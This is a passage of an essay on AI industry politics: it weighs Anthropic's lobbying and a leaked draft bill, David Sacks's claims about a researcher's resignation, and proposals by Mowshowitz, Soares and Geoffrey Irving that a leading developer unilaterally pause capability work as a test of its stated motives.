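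Anthropic's earlier lobbying gives more support to the suspicion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft of an Anthropic bill that would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a rival bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Companies often prefer one national law to many state ones, so the draft doesn't prove bad faith, but it shows that a company can ask for regulation and reduce it at the same time.

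Sacks also suggested in September that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The shares that Coxon gave up make this less likely. Coxon also went further than his former employer, saying that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable (CTech's *Gambling with our lives*). Even if Sacks were right about everyone's motives, that would not show that the danger is small, since people can profit from a warning that is true.

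Developers could give stronger evidence of their motives by slowing down before anyone else agreed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that people building something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. Soares is less certain that they must stop, but argues that anyone building superintelligence must do everything possible to change the conditions that make building it seem necessary.

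A company can stop racing without giving up for good. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a leading company stop work on making its models more capable, move the staff to safety research and products, and invite other companies to pause too. If they didn't, it would resume training. The company would lose some of its lead but could still compete with its rivals.

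Such a pause would test the claim that developers race only because others do. If the claim is true, a company with a comfortable lead should be willing to risk part of it to find out whether its rivals would stop too. A refusal would suggest that the benefits, the money or the wish to be first also matter, but it would not prove this, because the company might believe that losing even a few months would let a more dangerous rival win. Irving also warns that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was working, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.
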